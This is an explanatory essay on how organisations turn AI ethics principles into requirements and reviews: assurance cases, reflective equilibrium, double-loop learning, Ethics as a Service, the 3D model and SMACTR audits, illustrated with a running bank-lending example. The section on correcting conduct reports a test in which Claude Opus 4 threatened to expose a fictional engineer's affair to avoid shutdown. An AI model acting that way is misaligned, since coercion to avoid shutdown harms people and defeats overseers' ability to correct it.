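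Engineers already have a format that suits this kind of revision, the assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system will work as intended in a particular setting. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the UK offshore industry adopted safety cases after the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion. Porter and colleagues, like Burr and Leslie, want developers to argue for ethical claims in the same way. The paper's template starts from the claim that using a system is ethically acceptable, meaning that none of the people it affects could reasonably object. Developers support this with narrower claims based on the four principles of medical ethics, and back those with evidence.

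An assurance case for the lending model should state the assumption that past borrowers resemble current applicants. The nurse's refusal casts doubt on that assumption, and the committee could then see at once which claims depend on it. Porter and colleagues expect affected people to help fill in and check each case, and accept that this may change the template itself. Their example is an imaginary robotaxi service, so it can't show how often real cases would require such changes.

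Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, proposes reflective equilibrium by name for language models. The AI company Anthropic trains its models with a "constitution", a written set of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Brophy thinks this already resembles reflective equilibrium, but objected in May 2025 that developers were changing the model to fit the principles and not the other way round. The proposal has four phases:

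1. Developers draft a constitution from expert advice, public input and existing documents, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
2. They ask a varied group of people how the model should behave in particular scenarios, and test the draft against the answers.
3. They examine both the draft and the answers in the light of ethical theories, law and research on bias.
4. They revise whatever conflicts, and continue after release, so that a model's behaviour in hard cases can lead them to rewrite or drop a principle.

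Brophy also suggests scoring how well a model's judgements fit its principles. Persistent contradictions would prompt a human review of the constitution, though Brophy warns that such a score could oversimplify moral theories. The whole proposal is an untested design. Brophy admits that the comparison with human reflection is limited, because a model's outputs are not beliefs. The developers therefore have to do the reflecting, and they may care more about safe behaviour than about whether their principles are justified.

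Asscher and Musolesi use "equilibrium" differently, to mean the balance a model strikes between professional and general ethics in a given situation. They suggest finding that balance by giving a model a series of scenarios that differ only slightly, much as the committee varied the nurse's case. This could show how a model weighs the two, but somebody would still have to judge whether it weighs them well.

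### Correcting conduct and correcting the rule

Two terms from Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, help describe what happened at the bank. As the profile *Chris Argyris* explains, he and Donald Schön developed models of single-loop and double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people change what they do to meet a goal or rule, while in double-loop learning they also question the goal or rule. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold. A thermostat capable of double-loop learning would also check whether its temperature setting was right.

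Retraining the model to bring its wrongful refusals of women back within the limit is single-loop learning. Writing a new norm because of the nurse is double-loop learning. The bank needs both, and its reviewers have to work out which one a problem calls for. For example, in a test that Brophy discusses, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Brophy reasonably treats this as a failure of equilibrium between the model's principles and its behaviour. But the test gives no reason to rewrite a principle against harming people, because the fault was in the behaviour.

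Going through the same checklist every quarter is single-loop learning. It can catch a model that has started to miss its targets, but it would miss the nurse's case every time if no question on the list was about breaks in earnings. A repeated checklist becomes a review cycle only when the people using it can change the questions and look at cases the questions don't cover.

Double-loop learning is difficult partly because acting on a mistaken assumption can produce evidence that seems to support it. *Double Loop Learning (C. Argyris)*, from TECFA, an educational technology unit at the University of Geneva, describes a manager who believes his staff are passive and dependent. He rewards dependent behaviour, gets more of it and takes this as confirmation. A bank that refuses loans to people with career breaks has a similar problem, because it never finds out whether they would have repaid.

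TECFA recommends trying to disprove such assumptions. The bank could lend small amounts to a random sample of the people its model would refuse, and see how many repay. Some would default, which would cost the bank money and could harm the borrowers, so the committee would have to weigh those harms against what it expected to learn.

### Plan-do-check-act and responsible innovation

Many organisations already use a cycle called plan-do-check-act, which grew out of Walter Shewhart and W. Edwards Deming's work on quality control in manufacturing. People set an objective and decide how to meet it (plan), carry out the plan (do), compare the results with the objective (check), and then correct what went wrong or adopt what worked (act). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, follows the same approach.

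Plan-do-check-act requires someone to measure the results and someone to respond, whereas philosophers can reflect indefinitely. Its weakness is that people check the results against their own plan. If the plan only mentions equal errors between men and women, the bank could repeat the cycle for years without asking about career breaks. The team can question its objective when it plans the next round, but none of the four steps includes a reminder to do so.

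Responsible innovation, an approach to governing new technologies, does include that reminder. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out its four dimensions in 2013:

- Anticipation means asking "what if?" early and often, so that people can avoid some harms instead of learning from them. The bank might ask what would happen to people with career breaks if every lender bought the same model.
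- Reflexivity means that people examine their own assumptions and purposes, which makes double-loop learning a regular part of the work. The engineers might ask why they treat past repayment as the best sign of a good customer.
- Inclusion means bringing in outsiders, especially the people a technology affects. Refused applicants could tell the committee about problems that never show up in the bank's records.
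- Responsiveness means being able and willing to change course. A bank that listens carefully to refused applicants, but has signed a five-year contract for a model it can't alter, is not responsive.

Inclusion can be demanding. *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap* argues that groups of connected organisations should provide the shared platforms that the necessary discussion requires.

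Including the nurse is also hard to reconcile with Rawls's conditions. She stands to gain from the committee's decision, so her view of her own refusal would not strictly count as a considered judgement. Later philosophers have tried more public versions of the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, in a study of disadvantage, interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, then revised their theory in response. The bank has a further reason to hear the nurse, because committee members whose bonuses depend on its profits also stand to gain, and excluding only her would bias the discussion in their favour.

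### Is "implementation" the wrong picture?

The example so far has treated the bank's principle and its lending as separate, with a committee going between them. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, object to this picture of a gap between principles and practice that toolkits and frameworks should bridge. It implies that the two are separate, that work moves in a straight line from one to the other, and that neither changes. In their fieldwork at three start-ups, Ruster and Davis found that principles and practices were integrated, the work was not linear, and values changed with time and circumstance.

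Ibitoye, Makuochi and Orji (2025) reach a similar view through theory in *Rethinking responsible AI from ethical pillars to sociotechnical practice*. They criticise frameworks that treat responsibility as a static matter of compliance. They see it as something people keep negotiating, with responsibility spread across design, deployment, governance and public debate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity*, Bennett likewise objects that common governance approaches assume predictable pipelines and static outputs.

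*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), which draws on interviews with people working on AI against human trafficking, argues that principles and practices are recursive, meaning that each keeps reshaping the other. People clarify, dispute and reformulate their ethical commitments when they work with particular datasets, users and problems. Many important decisions also look purely technical. At the bank, somebody has to define a default, and may never think of this as a question about fairness. But if a payment three weeks late counts as a default, people with irregular wages will look like worse risks, and "equal errors" may no longer mean what the committee intended.

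Even if "be fair" had a single fixed meaning, the translation would need repeating because requirements can go out of date. These researchers make the stronger claim that people partly work out what a principle means by trying to act on it. The nurse's case fits their view, since the committee did not know what it thought about career breaks until it had to consider one.

The fieldwork is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Ruster and Davis studied only three organisations, all actively reworking their principles, so it is not surprising that the principles changed. A large bank that approved its principles years ago might fit the account they reject much better. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, a review of why guidelines fail to affect practice, lists a lack of internal advocacy and accountability as one of five groups of reasons. If engineers know about the limit on wrongful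 refusals but ignore it because no manager cares, the bank has failed to implement its requirement in the ordinary sense of "implement".

Reviewers also need to be able to say that the bank has broken its own rules. They can't do that if whatever the bank does counts as a new interpretation of them. A reasonable compromise is to keep each requirement fixed between reviews and let people argue about its meaning at each review.

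### Can a cycle settle on whatever is convenient?

Suppose the bank had instead chosen equal approval, with a 10-point limit on the gap. The model's gap is 12 points and fixing it would be expensive, so the committee raises the limit to 15 and explains that being fair means taking reasonable steps. Then the employer closes, the gap reaches 18 points, and the committee raises the limit to 20. After each review, the principle, the requirement and the committee's judgements are consistent with one another. This could happen in practice, since some companies have weakened their published AI principles.

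Coherence alone does not rule this out. Richard Brandt, a utilitarian critic of Rawls, objected that a coherent set of beliefs can still be fiction. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, quoted in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, warns that beliefs may support each other only because of "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". Even sincere people can go wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), cited in the same entry, found that the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

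Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that it exposes such biases to criticism. Once the committee learns that order matters, for instance, it can discuss the cases again in a different order. Peter Singer thinks a method that absorbs every criticism in this way is close to empty. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge, but points out that people using the method still may not declare some beliefs justified in advance or leave awkward ones out. He also accepts that someone can carry out the process conscientiously and end up with unjustified principles, so a committee could too.

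The bank therefore needs safeguards besides coherence. Before it sees any results, the committee could write down how large a gap would count as failure. It could follow Elgin in giving earlier commitments the benefit of the doubt, so that anyone who wants a looser limit needs a reason other than the model's failure to meet the old one. If nobody has tried to build a better model, Daniels's demand for independent support would rule out the claim that none is possible. The committee could also include people who would lose from a looser limit. But these safeguards will achieve little if the managers who want the looser limit choose all the members.

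## Who does what in a repeated review

Managers who want a looser limit should not choose its reviewers. But outsiders would know too little about the bank's applicants, data and software to write every requirement. Morley and colleagues propose an arrangement they call Ethics as a Service, in which an independent board writes the principles and audits the company, while the company's staff work out what the principles mean for each system.

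### Too flexible or too strict

The group's proposal came from its earlier review of translational tools, which are checklists, toolkits, templates and other methods for helping developers apply a principle. The group concluded that almost all of these tools were either too flexible or too strict.

A tool is too flexible if a company can use it to justify whatever it already planned to do. For example, if a toolkit offers the bank a dozen measures of fairness, the engineers can try them all and report the one their model passes. A tool is too strict if it imposes a single answer where people reasonably disagree or circumstances differ. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) notes that leaving race out of the training data might reduce discrimination by a credit model, but a medical model may need that data to make accurate predictions.

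Morley and colleagues also complain that many tools can show engineers that a dataset is biased but offer little help in fixing it. They add that hardly anyone has tested whether using a tool changes how a system behaves, and that a tool developers use only once can make them complacent.

One proposed solution is to standardise the procedure and let the results vary. A company would justify its design decisions using principles it has agreed with the people its systems affect, and would review those principles periodically, perhaps every year. It would follow the same steps each time it turned a principle into technical standards, and would arrange oversight at three points, called validation, verification and evaluation.

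### The three review points at the bank

Validation means checking whether the company is developing the right system. At the bank, this review should happen before anyone trains a model. A model that only approves or rejects applicants would have to reject the nurse if she had no savings, but one that estimated how much each applicant could afford might let the bank offer her a smaller loan. Validation is also a good time to choose between equal approval, equal errors and equal repayment, because the choice affects which data the engineers need.

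Verification asks whether the company is developing the system in the right way. At the bank, the engineers would run their tests for wrongful refusals and career breaks. (Machine learning engineers often use "validation" for testing a model on data they held back from training. Here, that would be part of verification.)

Evaluation means checking whether the system still works as it should once people are using it, and whether the company should revise it. The bank would compare actual repayments with the model's estimates, recalculate the gaps between groups after the large employer closes, and read complaints from refused applicants.

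A model can do well at one review and badly at another. The bank's model might meet every limit its engineers test and still be the wrong system to build. If complaints keep coming from people who could have afforded half of what they asked for, adjusting the cut-off will not help much. The bank would have to go back to validation and reconsider what the model is for.

### Dividing the work between a board and the staff

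Morley and colleagues compare their proposal with two arrangements that they reject:

| Task | Company does everything | Ethics as a Service | Outside body does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the principles | Company | Board | Outside body |
| Define each principle for a particular system | Company | Company | Outside body |
| Choose the tools | Company | Company, from the board's approved list | Outside body |
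| Review the system at the three points | Company | Company | Outside body |
| Audit the results | Company | Board | Outside body |

They consider the first arrangement too flexible, because a company that does everything itself can fit its principles and its audits to its products. They consider the last too strict, because staff would only use the tools they were given and might stop thinking about ethics themselves.

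Under Ethics as a Service, the board must negotiate the principles with the people and businesses that the company's systems may affect, and they must be able to influence the design. The board also sets the process that staff follow, including how to shut down a system that breaches the principles and repair the damage. It audits the company's overall conduct as well as its finished products. No board member may work for the company, but members need access to its documents, data and code, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The staff must publish how they followed the process, and who made each decision, when and why.

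At the bank, the board would write "be fair" and the staff would decide whether that means equal approval rates, equal error rates or equal repayment rates. Most of the moral disagreement is about which of these to choose. The board would then audit the model against the staff's definition, so if the staff had picked one that their model already met, the board might find nothing wrong.

The board could prevent this by requiring staff to hear from refused applicants before they choose a definition, or by keeping tools that suit a weak definition off the approved list. But a board that approves only tools for measuring equal errors has more or less chosen the definition for the staff, so the division of labour is less clear than it appears in the table.

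It is also unclear who decides when a system has breached a principle. Morley and colleagues think it makes sense to call one algorithm fairer than another, but not to call an algorithm fair in absolute terms. Someone would still have to decide how unfair a model must be before the company shuts it down.

### The cloud-computing analogy

The name comes from cloud computing, in which companies rent computing services over the internet. With software as a service, the provider runs a finished program, such as web-based email, and customers can change very little. With infrastructure as a service, customers rent servers and storage and control what runs on them. Platform as a service is in between, with the provider supplying the operating system and storage and customers building their own applications on top.

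Ethics as a Service follows the platform model. The board supplies the principles, process and approved tools, and the staff use them to build something suited to their system. Google and other large technology firms have described their offers to audit customers' AI in similar terms, but Morley and colleagues say their paper does not support such claims.

The analogy helps explain who does what, but a cloud provider and an ethics board serve different people. A cloud provider works for its customers, who should be free to leave if they are unhappy. Morley and colleagues mention the risk of being locked in to one provider as a drawback of software as a service. An ethics board has to protect people who are not its customers, such as applicants the bank has refused. If the bank can replace its board after a critical audit, the board is not really independent.

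Cloud customers also notice when the service fails, because their applications stop working. But if an ethics board does its job badly, the bank may not notice. Its model will keep approving and refusing loans, and the people it wrongly refuses will usually not know that the refusal was a mistake.

### The Digital Catapult framework

Ethics as a Service has six authors, three of whom worked at Digital Catapult, a UK organisation that supports technology start-ups. A fourth, Luciano Floridi, chaired the independent ethics committee that Digital Catapult launched in July 2018 (Digital Catapult, 2018). The paper uses the committee's framework as its example of a translational tool.

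The framework has four levels. At the top are the five principles that Floridi and colleagues had drawn from earlier documents. The second level interprets them as seven concepts, and the third turns the concepts into questions:

| Principle | Concepts | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Be clear about the benefits; consider the business model | Who or what might benefit from the product? |
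| Non-maleficence | Know and manage the risks; use data responsibly | Do the training data suit the intended use? |
| Autonomy | Be open and understandable in communications | Does the company speak honestly about possible risks? |
| Justice | Promote diversity, equality and inclusion | Can the company find out whether the product harms the rights of any group? |
| Explicability | Be worthy of trust | Does anyone check the system over time and correct it? |

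The fourth level provides practical tools, such as software libraries for finding bias in data.

Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework* (2021) contains 79 questions for companies to consult around key milestones. Digital Catapult prefers questions to principles because questions don't assume one correct answer. But the bank could answer all 79 honestly and still choose any of the three meanings of a fair loan. For example, one question is whether the company has examined and documented potential biases in its data and has a plan to reduce them. A reviewer could check that the plan exists, but the framework doesn't specify how much bias is too much.

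A principle also loses some of its meaning between levels. Floridi and colleagues took autonomy to mean that people can choose which decisions to hand to a machine, but the framework matches it with clear communication. The bank could explain its model clearly and still give applicants no way to ask for a human decision.

### What became of the pilot

In 2021, Morley and colleagues reported that Digital Catapult was running a partial pilot of Ethics as a Service, made up of the framework, the ethics committee and consultations with start-ups. They left open whether the idea would work. According to Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020), more than 35 start-ups had received a consultation by April 2020. Two committee members led each consultation, at the beginning of the start-up's time on a support programme. Digital Catapult had also completed two year-long "deep dives",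 in which a company works through an ethics plan in stages, and had six more under way.

The discussions raised the problem of consent. At one manufacturing site, employees received a notice and a request for consent when a manager added them to an application, but Digital Catapult points out that workers may not feel able to refuse. Many founders also assumed that obeying data protection law was enough for responsible data use, so the advisers repeatedly had to ask what else the company could do.

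Founders generally liked the consultations, but some wanted to know who in the company should handle each question and which questions to address first. Many asked for a checklist. Digital Catapult refused because it wanted companies to keep reflecting rather than do the minimum for a stamp of approval.

The committee members also chose only to give advice, not to rule on whether a company was ethical, which they thought made the discussions more candid. They may be right, but the pilot therefore did not test the board's audits. Without those audits, Ethics as a Service has little protection against companies that choose convenient definitions.

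Digital Catapult later stopped using consultations as its main approach. Its case study on the UK government's website, *Ethics upskilling and tool development for startups*, concludes that consultations "only create limited change" without longer support. Advisers spent most of each session learning about the start-up's background and had no guidance on solving the problems they found. Digital Catapult replaced the consultations with a series of workshops, each providing a tool for one area of ethics, and sessions where founders could learn from one another. Start-ups now set their own priorities, and Digital Catapult admits that the programme depends on their willingness to take the tools seriously. By March 2025, Innovate UK Business Connect's *Responsible AI mentors* (2025) was advertising for volunteers to advise start-ups on a later Digital Catapult programme.

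The workshops gave more of the work back to the companies, closer to the arrangement Morley and colleagues had rejected as too flexible. Digital Catapult's verdict on its consultations is fairly credible because it goes against the organisation's incentive to call them a success. But Digital Catapult gives no figures for how many companies changed a product, and a single meeting at the start of a programme is a poor test of a proposal for repeated review.

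### Who is responsible inside the company?

Ethics as a Service assigns tasks to "the company" without saying which employees should do them. The founders who asked who should answer each question raised a common problem. Digital Catapult's *Challenges to Responsible AI Adoption in Industry* (2021), written with UK organisations that use or buy AI, also reports that roles and responsibilities are hard to define.

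In a 2021 study, Morley and colleagues surveyed 54 people working on AI and interviewed six more. When asked who should make sure that products are ethical, 24% said everyone involved, and only 13% named the executive team. Fewer than two thirds were confident they knew whom to approach with a concern, and just 6% had used an external ethics audit. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the study did not test Ethics as a Service, but the results suggest that many companies would not know who should do the staff's half of the work. Interviewees warned that employees who take this on without support from senior managers risk burnout and retaliation.

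Dotan (2023), in *Knowledge, Workflow, Oversight*, recommends putting one person in charge of AI ethics, with enough influence to enforce the company's policies. The company should also decide which problems would stop a feature from moving to the next stage and which would require taking it offline. At the bank, the head of lending would have enough influence but also a strong interest in releasing the model. Dotan therefore also recommends external audits and a safe way for other employees to report concerns.

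### The 3D model

The 3D model, which dates from 2025, concentrates on the developers. It consists of two main questions for each of three stages:

- Design: what are we building, and should we build it at all?
- Development: how should we build it, and why that way?
- Deployment: where would it be ethical to use the system, and whom will it affect?

These stages roughly match validation, verification and evaluation, and developers may return to an earlier stage after learning something at a later one. Each main question has several follow-ups. At deployment, for instance, developers consider where their training data came from and whether the system will work in a different setting. The bank's engineers would have to consider these questions before using a model trained on personal loans to assess small businesses.

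Developers can record their answers and end each stage with a recommendation. Suppose the bank's team advises going ahead only if the model can treat people with career breaks fairly, and managers release it without checking. The record would show that the managers had received the warning. The review process's designers hope that such records will make people more careful and protect developers whose advice managers ignore. But if developers expect to be blamed for what they wrote, some will keep their doubts to themselves.

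The main example is Recall, a Microsoft feature that helped people find things they had done on their computers. It took screenshots every few seconds and stored information from them in an unencrypted database, which could have exposed passwords and financial details. Asking whether to build Recall, and how to protect the data, might have prevented this. But the right questions are much easier to pick after a product has failed, and a team keen to release Recall could have answered that the convenience outweighed the risk.

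The 3D model does not translate principles into requirements, and its designers accept this. Developers don't need training in ethical theory to use it, because senior managers are supposed to handle the principles. Unlike the Digital Catapult framework, it requires developers to decide explicitly whether to build the system, but it gives them no standard for deciding.

### Five choices for military guidance

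Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, examine guidance from US and Australian defence organisations on applying AI principles, and object that it leaves too much to developers. The US Department of Defense assigns tasks to particular offices, but does not explain what to do when principles conflict. Its Defense Innovation Unit gives developers questions, such as whether they have identified the stakeholders, without explaining what counts as a good answer. The Australian method makes named people accountable for each risk, but does not show how to turn its broad headings into requirements.

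In research generally, it may be reasonable to let the people doing the work decide what is ethically acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues call this unacceptable in high-risk areas such as defence, because researchers, developers and operators may lack the expertise. They want the organisation to settle five matters when it writes its guidance:

1. How to divide a system's life into stages. With too few stages, people overlook risks, but with too many, the guidance becomes unwieldy and soon goes out of date.
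2. Whom to involve, and how. An organisation can consult people and then do the ethical analysis itself, or let them take part in reaching the conclusions. Military secrecy makes the latter difficult, because participants need to know about the system.
3. What accountability should achieve. It can make people follow the principles, explain their conduct, submit to an investigation or face consequences, and each aim may need different tools.
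4. How to audit. The organisation has to choose when to audit, whether to use its own staff or outsiders, and how far to rely on numerical measures, which can't capture how the meaning of fairness changes between contexts.
5. What to make transparent. This could be how the system works, or how and why people built it. If some of this has to stay secret, the organisation can still publish the criteria it used to decide what to disclose.

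The right choices depend on the risk. Software for ordering uniforms needs less scrutiny than a weapon. One country can probably handle accountability for a biased recruitment tool on its own, but if the use of an AI weapon breaks the laws of war, international bodies will be involved.

The first choice points to a weakness in the 3D model, whose three stages are very broad. At the bank, development would cover collecting data, training the model and testing it. A separate review of the data before anyone trains a model on it could reveal that the records include very few people with career breaks.

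Blanchard and colleagues offer some initial recommendations, but they leave the choices to each organisation and refer readers elsewhere for a method of deriving requirements. A defence ministry that read their paper would know what it had to decide but would still need criteria for deciding well. Blanchard and colleagues criticise the Defense Innovation Unit's questions for much the same reason.

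### Who can change a requirement or a principle?

The three proposals give different people the power to make changes, and none has much evidence behind it:

| Proposal | Who may change a requirement | Who may change a principle | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics as a Service | The company's staff, within the board's process | The board, after negotiating with the people affected | A partial pilot with no audits |
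| 3D model | The development team, within the company's policies | Senior managers | None; nobody had tested it when it was published |
| Defence guidance choices | The organisation, after involving stakeholders | Not covered; the paper takes the principles as given | None; the choices come from a literature review that the UK Ministry of Defence funded |

Suppose the nurse complains about being refused a loan. Under Ethics as a Service, the bank's staff could write the new norm about career breaks themselves, and the board might first hear of it at its next audit. Under the 3D model, the developers could go back to the design questions and change the system if someone passed the complaint on to them. If the bank followed Blanchard and colleagues and treated lending as high-risk, the developers could not decide alone. The decision would take longer, but people with more expertise in ethics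 could check it.

Changing a principle would be harder. The staff might conclude that, besides treating applicants fairly, the bank should help people returning to work after caring for a relative. Under Ethics as a Service, only the board could add that principle, and its next review might be almost a year away. Morley and colleagues do not explain how staff, or the nurse, could ask for an earlier review.

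## Reviewing a system before release

The proposals so far divide up the work of a review, but reviewers also need to know what to read, test and write down. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for a company to check a system against its own principles before releasing it. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The procedure is an ethics-based audit, meaning a structured check against ethical principles that goes beyond what the law requires. It is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The "artifacts" are mostly documents.

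| Stage | Question | Who acts | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What is the system for, and whom could it harm? | The product team supplies its plans and principles; auditors assess them | Ethical review; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Who is building it, how, and what could fail? | Auditors interview engineers and other staff | List of people involved; overview of the system; interview report; first list of failures |
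| Artifact collection | Has the team documented its data and model? | The product team supplies documents; auditors check them | Checklist; descriptions of the data and the model |
| Testing | Does the system put any principle at risk? | Auditors | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | What should the company do now? | Auditors and engineers write a plan; managers use it to decide on release | Plan for reducing risks; full record; summary report |

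Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an imaginary consultancy, Company X, which builds AI for clients. Its five principles cover transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in photo booths. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse, like those some child protection services already use.

### Scoping and mapping

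During scoping, auditors read the client's request, confirm which principles apply and look at similar products elsewhere. They hardly touch the system at this stage. The social impact assessment then describes how the system might change people's lives, and how severe any harm would be in that setting. Raji and colleagues want outside experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers for a first opinion, then asking whether they might later have reason to regret it.

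At this stage, the photo booth looks nearly harmless, because the worst outcome seems to be a customer who feels left out or wants a refund. Mistakes by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or the break-up of a family.

During mapping, the auditors find out how the team works and who made which decisions. They interview engineers partly to learn about choices that don't show up in the performance figures. For example, tuning the screening tool to raise fewer false alarms usually makes it miss more children in danger. False alarms overwhelm staff and can separate families that might have recovered, while a missed case can leave a child injured or dead. How to weigh these harms is a decision about values, but an engineer may have made it while choosing a measure of accuracy.

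Mapping reveals more problems with the photo booth. Some autistic people express emotion differently, and in some cultures people don't smile for formal photographs. The booth would exclude these customers by design, however well the model recognised smiles.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

During mapping, the auditors also start a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for listing the ways a product could fail. For each part of a product or step in a process, a team writes down what could go wrong, why, what would happen and how anyone would notice. The method goes back to a US military procedure of 1949, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), and Ford introduced it to the car industry in the 1970s. In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to look for ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

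Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect in advance. They multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and start with the highest. A team might score three failures of the screening tool like this (the scores are invented):

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
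| The tool flags a family that poses no danger | 7 | 6 | 6 | 252 |
| The tool's labels don't match the terms a local office uses, so staff lose time | 3 | 9 | 9 | 243 |
| The tool gives a low score to a child in serious danger | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |

Although each score is defensible, the ranking is not, because the team would fix the confusing labels before dealing with a failure that could kill a child.

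*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) explains that the scores only put things in order, so multiplying them makes no sense. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Likelihood scores have the same problem. On the scale in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the lowest score means that a failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and the highest means that it happens more than 5% of the time. The highest score is ten times the lowest, but the failures it describes are more than 500 times as frequent.

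Very different failures can also get the same number. Fifteen combinations of scores multiply to 360. Under the car industry's criteria, one describes a dangerous fault that occurs without warning, but that engineers have a fairly good chance of catching before production. Another describes a flaw in the car's finish that they can't catch. Both problems affect about one car in three.

Wheeler suggests scoring severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and writing the three scores side by side in that order instead of multiplying them. The child in danger might get 524, the wrongly flagged family 433 and the confusing labels 255, which is a much more sensible order. A reader of Wheeler's column pointed out that on a longer scale, 811 would outrank 799, although the second failure is almost as severe, far more likely and much harder to detect. No formula will get every case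 right, so a team should probably have to respond to every severe failure, whatever its other scores, and use the ranking only to decide where to start.

Practitioners doubt that they could supply the scores at all. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies whose work includes assessing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They liked the structure FMEA would give them, but one researcher said of possible future harms, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Others noted that a method built around components can easily miss the setting in which people use a system. These were first impressions, since the interviewer had explained FMEA in about five minutes using the example of a car tyre.

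FMEA also has no step for deciding whether to build the product. It might make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but it doesn't address objections to automating gender classification at all. In SMACTR, those objections belong in the ethical review during scoping, which a company would skip if it went straight to listing failures.

### Checking the documents

In the third stage, the auditors check that the product team has written all the documents the audit needs. The most important are datasheets and model cards. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how people collected it and what it is suitable for. A model card gives a model's intended use and how well it works for different groups. If either is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the team do so.

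The photo booth's model card warns that someone might misuse the model by treating a smile as proof of a good mood. The datasheet covers CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 face images that the team used to train the model. The collection is fairly balanced by gender (58% female) but not by age or skin tone.

Raji and colleagues appear to have swapped the skin-tone figures. They report that 14.2% of the faces are lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, but their source, *Diversity in Faces* (2019), gives the reverse. The audit later recommends adding more people from under-represented groups, so a team that relied on the swapped figures would collect more lighter-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse. Anyone could find the mistake in a few minutes by looking up the source, which is a good reason for auditors to check a datasheet's contents as well as its existence. The original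 table also comes with a warning that "darker" and "lighter" do not mean the same thing in every dataset it covers.

### Testing

The auditors use the list of failures to decide what to test first, and then try to make the system fail. For the photo booth, they might make images designed to confuse the model. For the screening tool, they run a varied set of profiles and change details correlated with race or poverty to see whether the scores change.

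In the example, the smile detector works less well for some under-represented groups, which puts the justice principle at risk. Both projects put privacy at risk because one uses children's records and the other uses faces. The clients are imaginary, so these findings show what the auditors should look for but are not evidence that real auditors would find it.

The auditors then rate each risk as high, medium or low by combining its severity with its likelihood. They take severity from the impact assessment and the interviews, and estimate likelihood from how often the failure happened in testing. This estimate can be wrong because people who are trying to break a system see some failures much more often than ordinary users do, and miss the failures they didn't think of.

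### Fix, release or abandon

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and work with the engineers on a plan. For the photo booth, the plan could be to retrain the model on more varied faces, switch the smile trigger off unless a customer asks for it, and explain how the booth stores images. Once the team has done this, Company X can release the product.

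The screening tool may not be released. Company X has to ask whether this is an acceptable use of AI and whether its team can make the tool safe enough, and it might pause or cancel the project as a result. The audit gives managers reasons to stop the project, but SMACTR does not authorize auditors to require it.

Engineers who learn that a model works better for some groups will want to know how close to equal its performance has to be. Raji and colleagues do not answer this, but they point out that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and suggest that companies could develop similar thresholds for ethics. SMACTR therefore depends on the company having already turned its principles into requirements. If the bank had never chosen between equal approval rates and equal error rates, its auditors would have accurate figures for both at this stage but could not tell whether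 the model had passed.

Everything the audit produces goes into a "design history file", an idea borrowed from medical devices. US law requires makers of these devices to document each stage of development, and they must update their hazard analysis as they discover new hazards. The AI version should let someone reconstruct the main decisions later, and the auditors base their summary report on it. The file also gives the next audit a starting point, since mapping includes reading the records of earlier versions. If Company X built a second smile detector, its auditors could begin with the customers the first one missed.

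### What insiders and outsiders can see

SMACTR is an internal audit, which means that the auditors work for the company. Raji and colleagues prefer this mainly because of access:

| | Internal auditors | External auditors |
|---|---|---|
| What they can examine | Training data, unfinished models, documents and staff | Usually only the system's outputs |
| When they can start | While the team is still planning | Usually after release |
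| Main weakness | They share the company's interests | They can't easily trace a problem to its cause |

An outsider could test the photo booth with a varied group of volunteers and find out whose smiles it fails to detect, but only someone with access to the training data could tell whether people like them were missing from it. The outsider's test would also come after release, when the booth would already have failed to work for some customers.

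Outsiders can still learn a great deal from a system's outputs. In one well-known case, independent researchers tested commercial face-analysis software and found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Outsiders can also have better access than Raji and colleagues assume. The board in Ethics as a Service, for example, would see a company's data and code.

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors will find it hard to stay objective, and that an audit can turn into a way of managing the company's reputation. They advise auditors to be mindful of their own biases and their employer's, but this is unlikely to be enough. They note that internal audits help control risk in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, but only alongside other checks that regulators require.

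Access does not guarantee influence either. Several practitioners in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* described managers who judge product teams by what they launch. An ethics analyst said it was hard to get such teams to reduce risks "because they just want to launch the product". These teams can avoid ethical review where it is optional.

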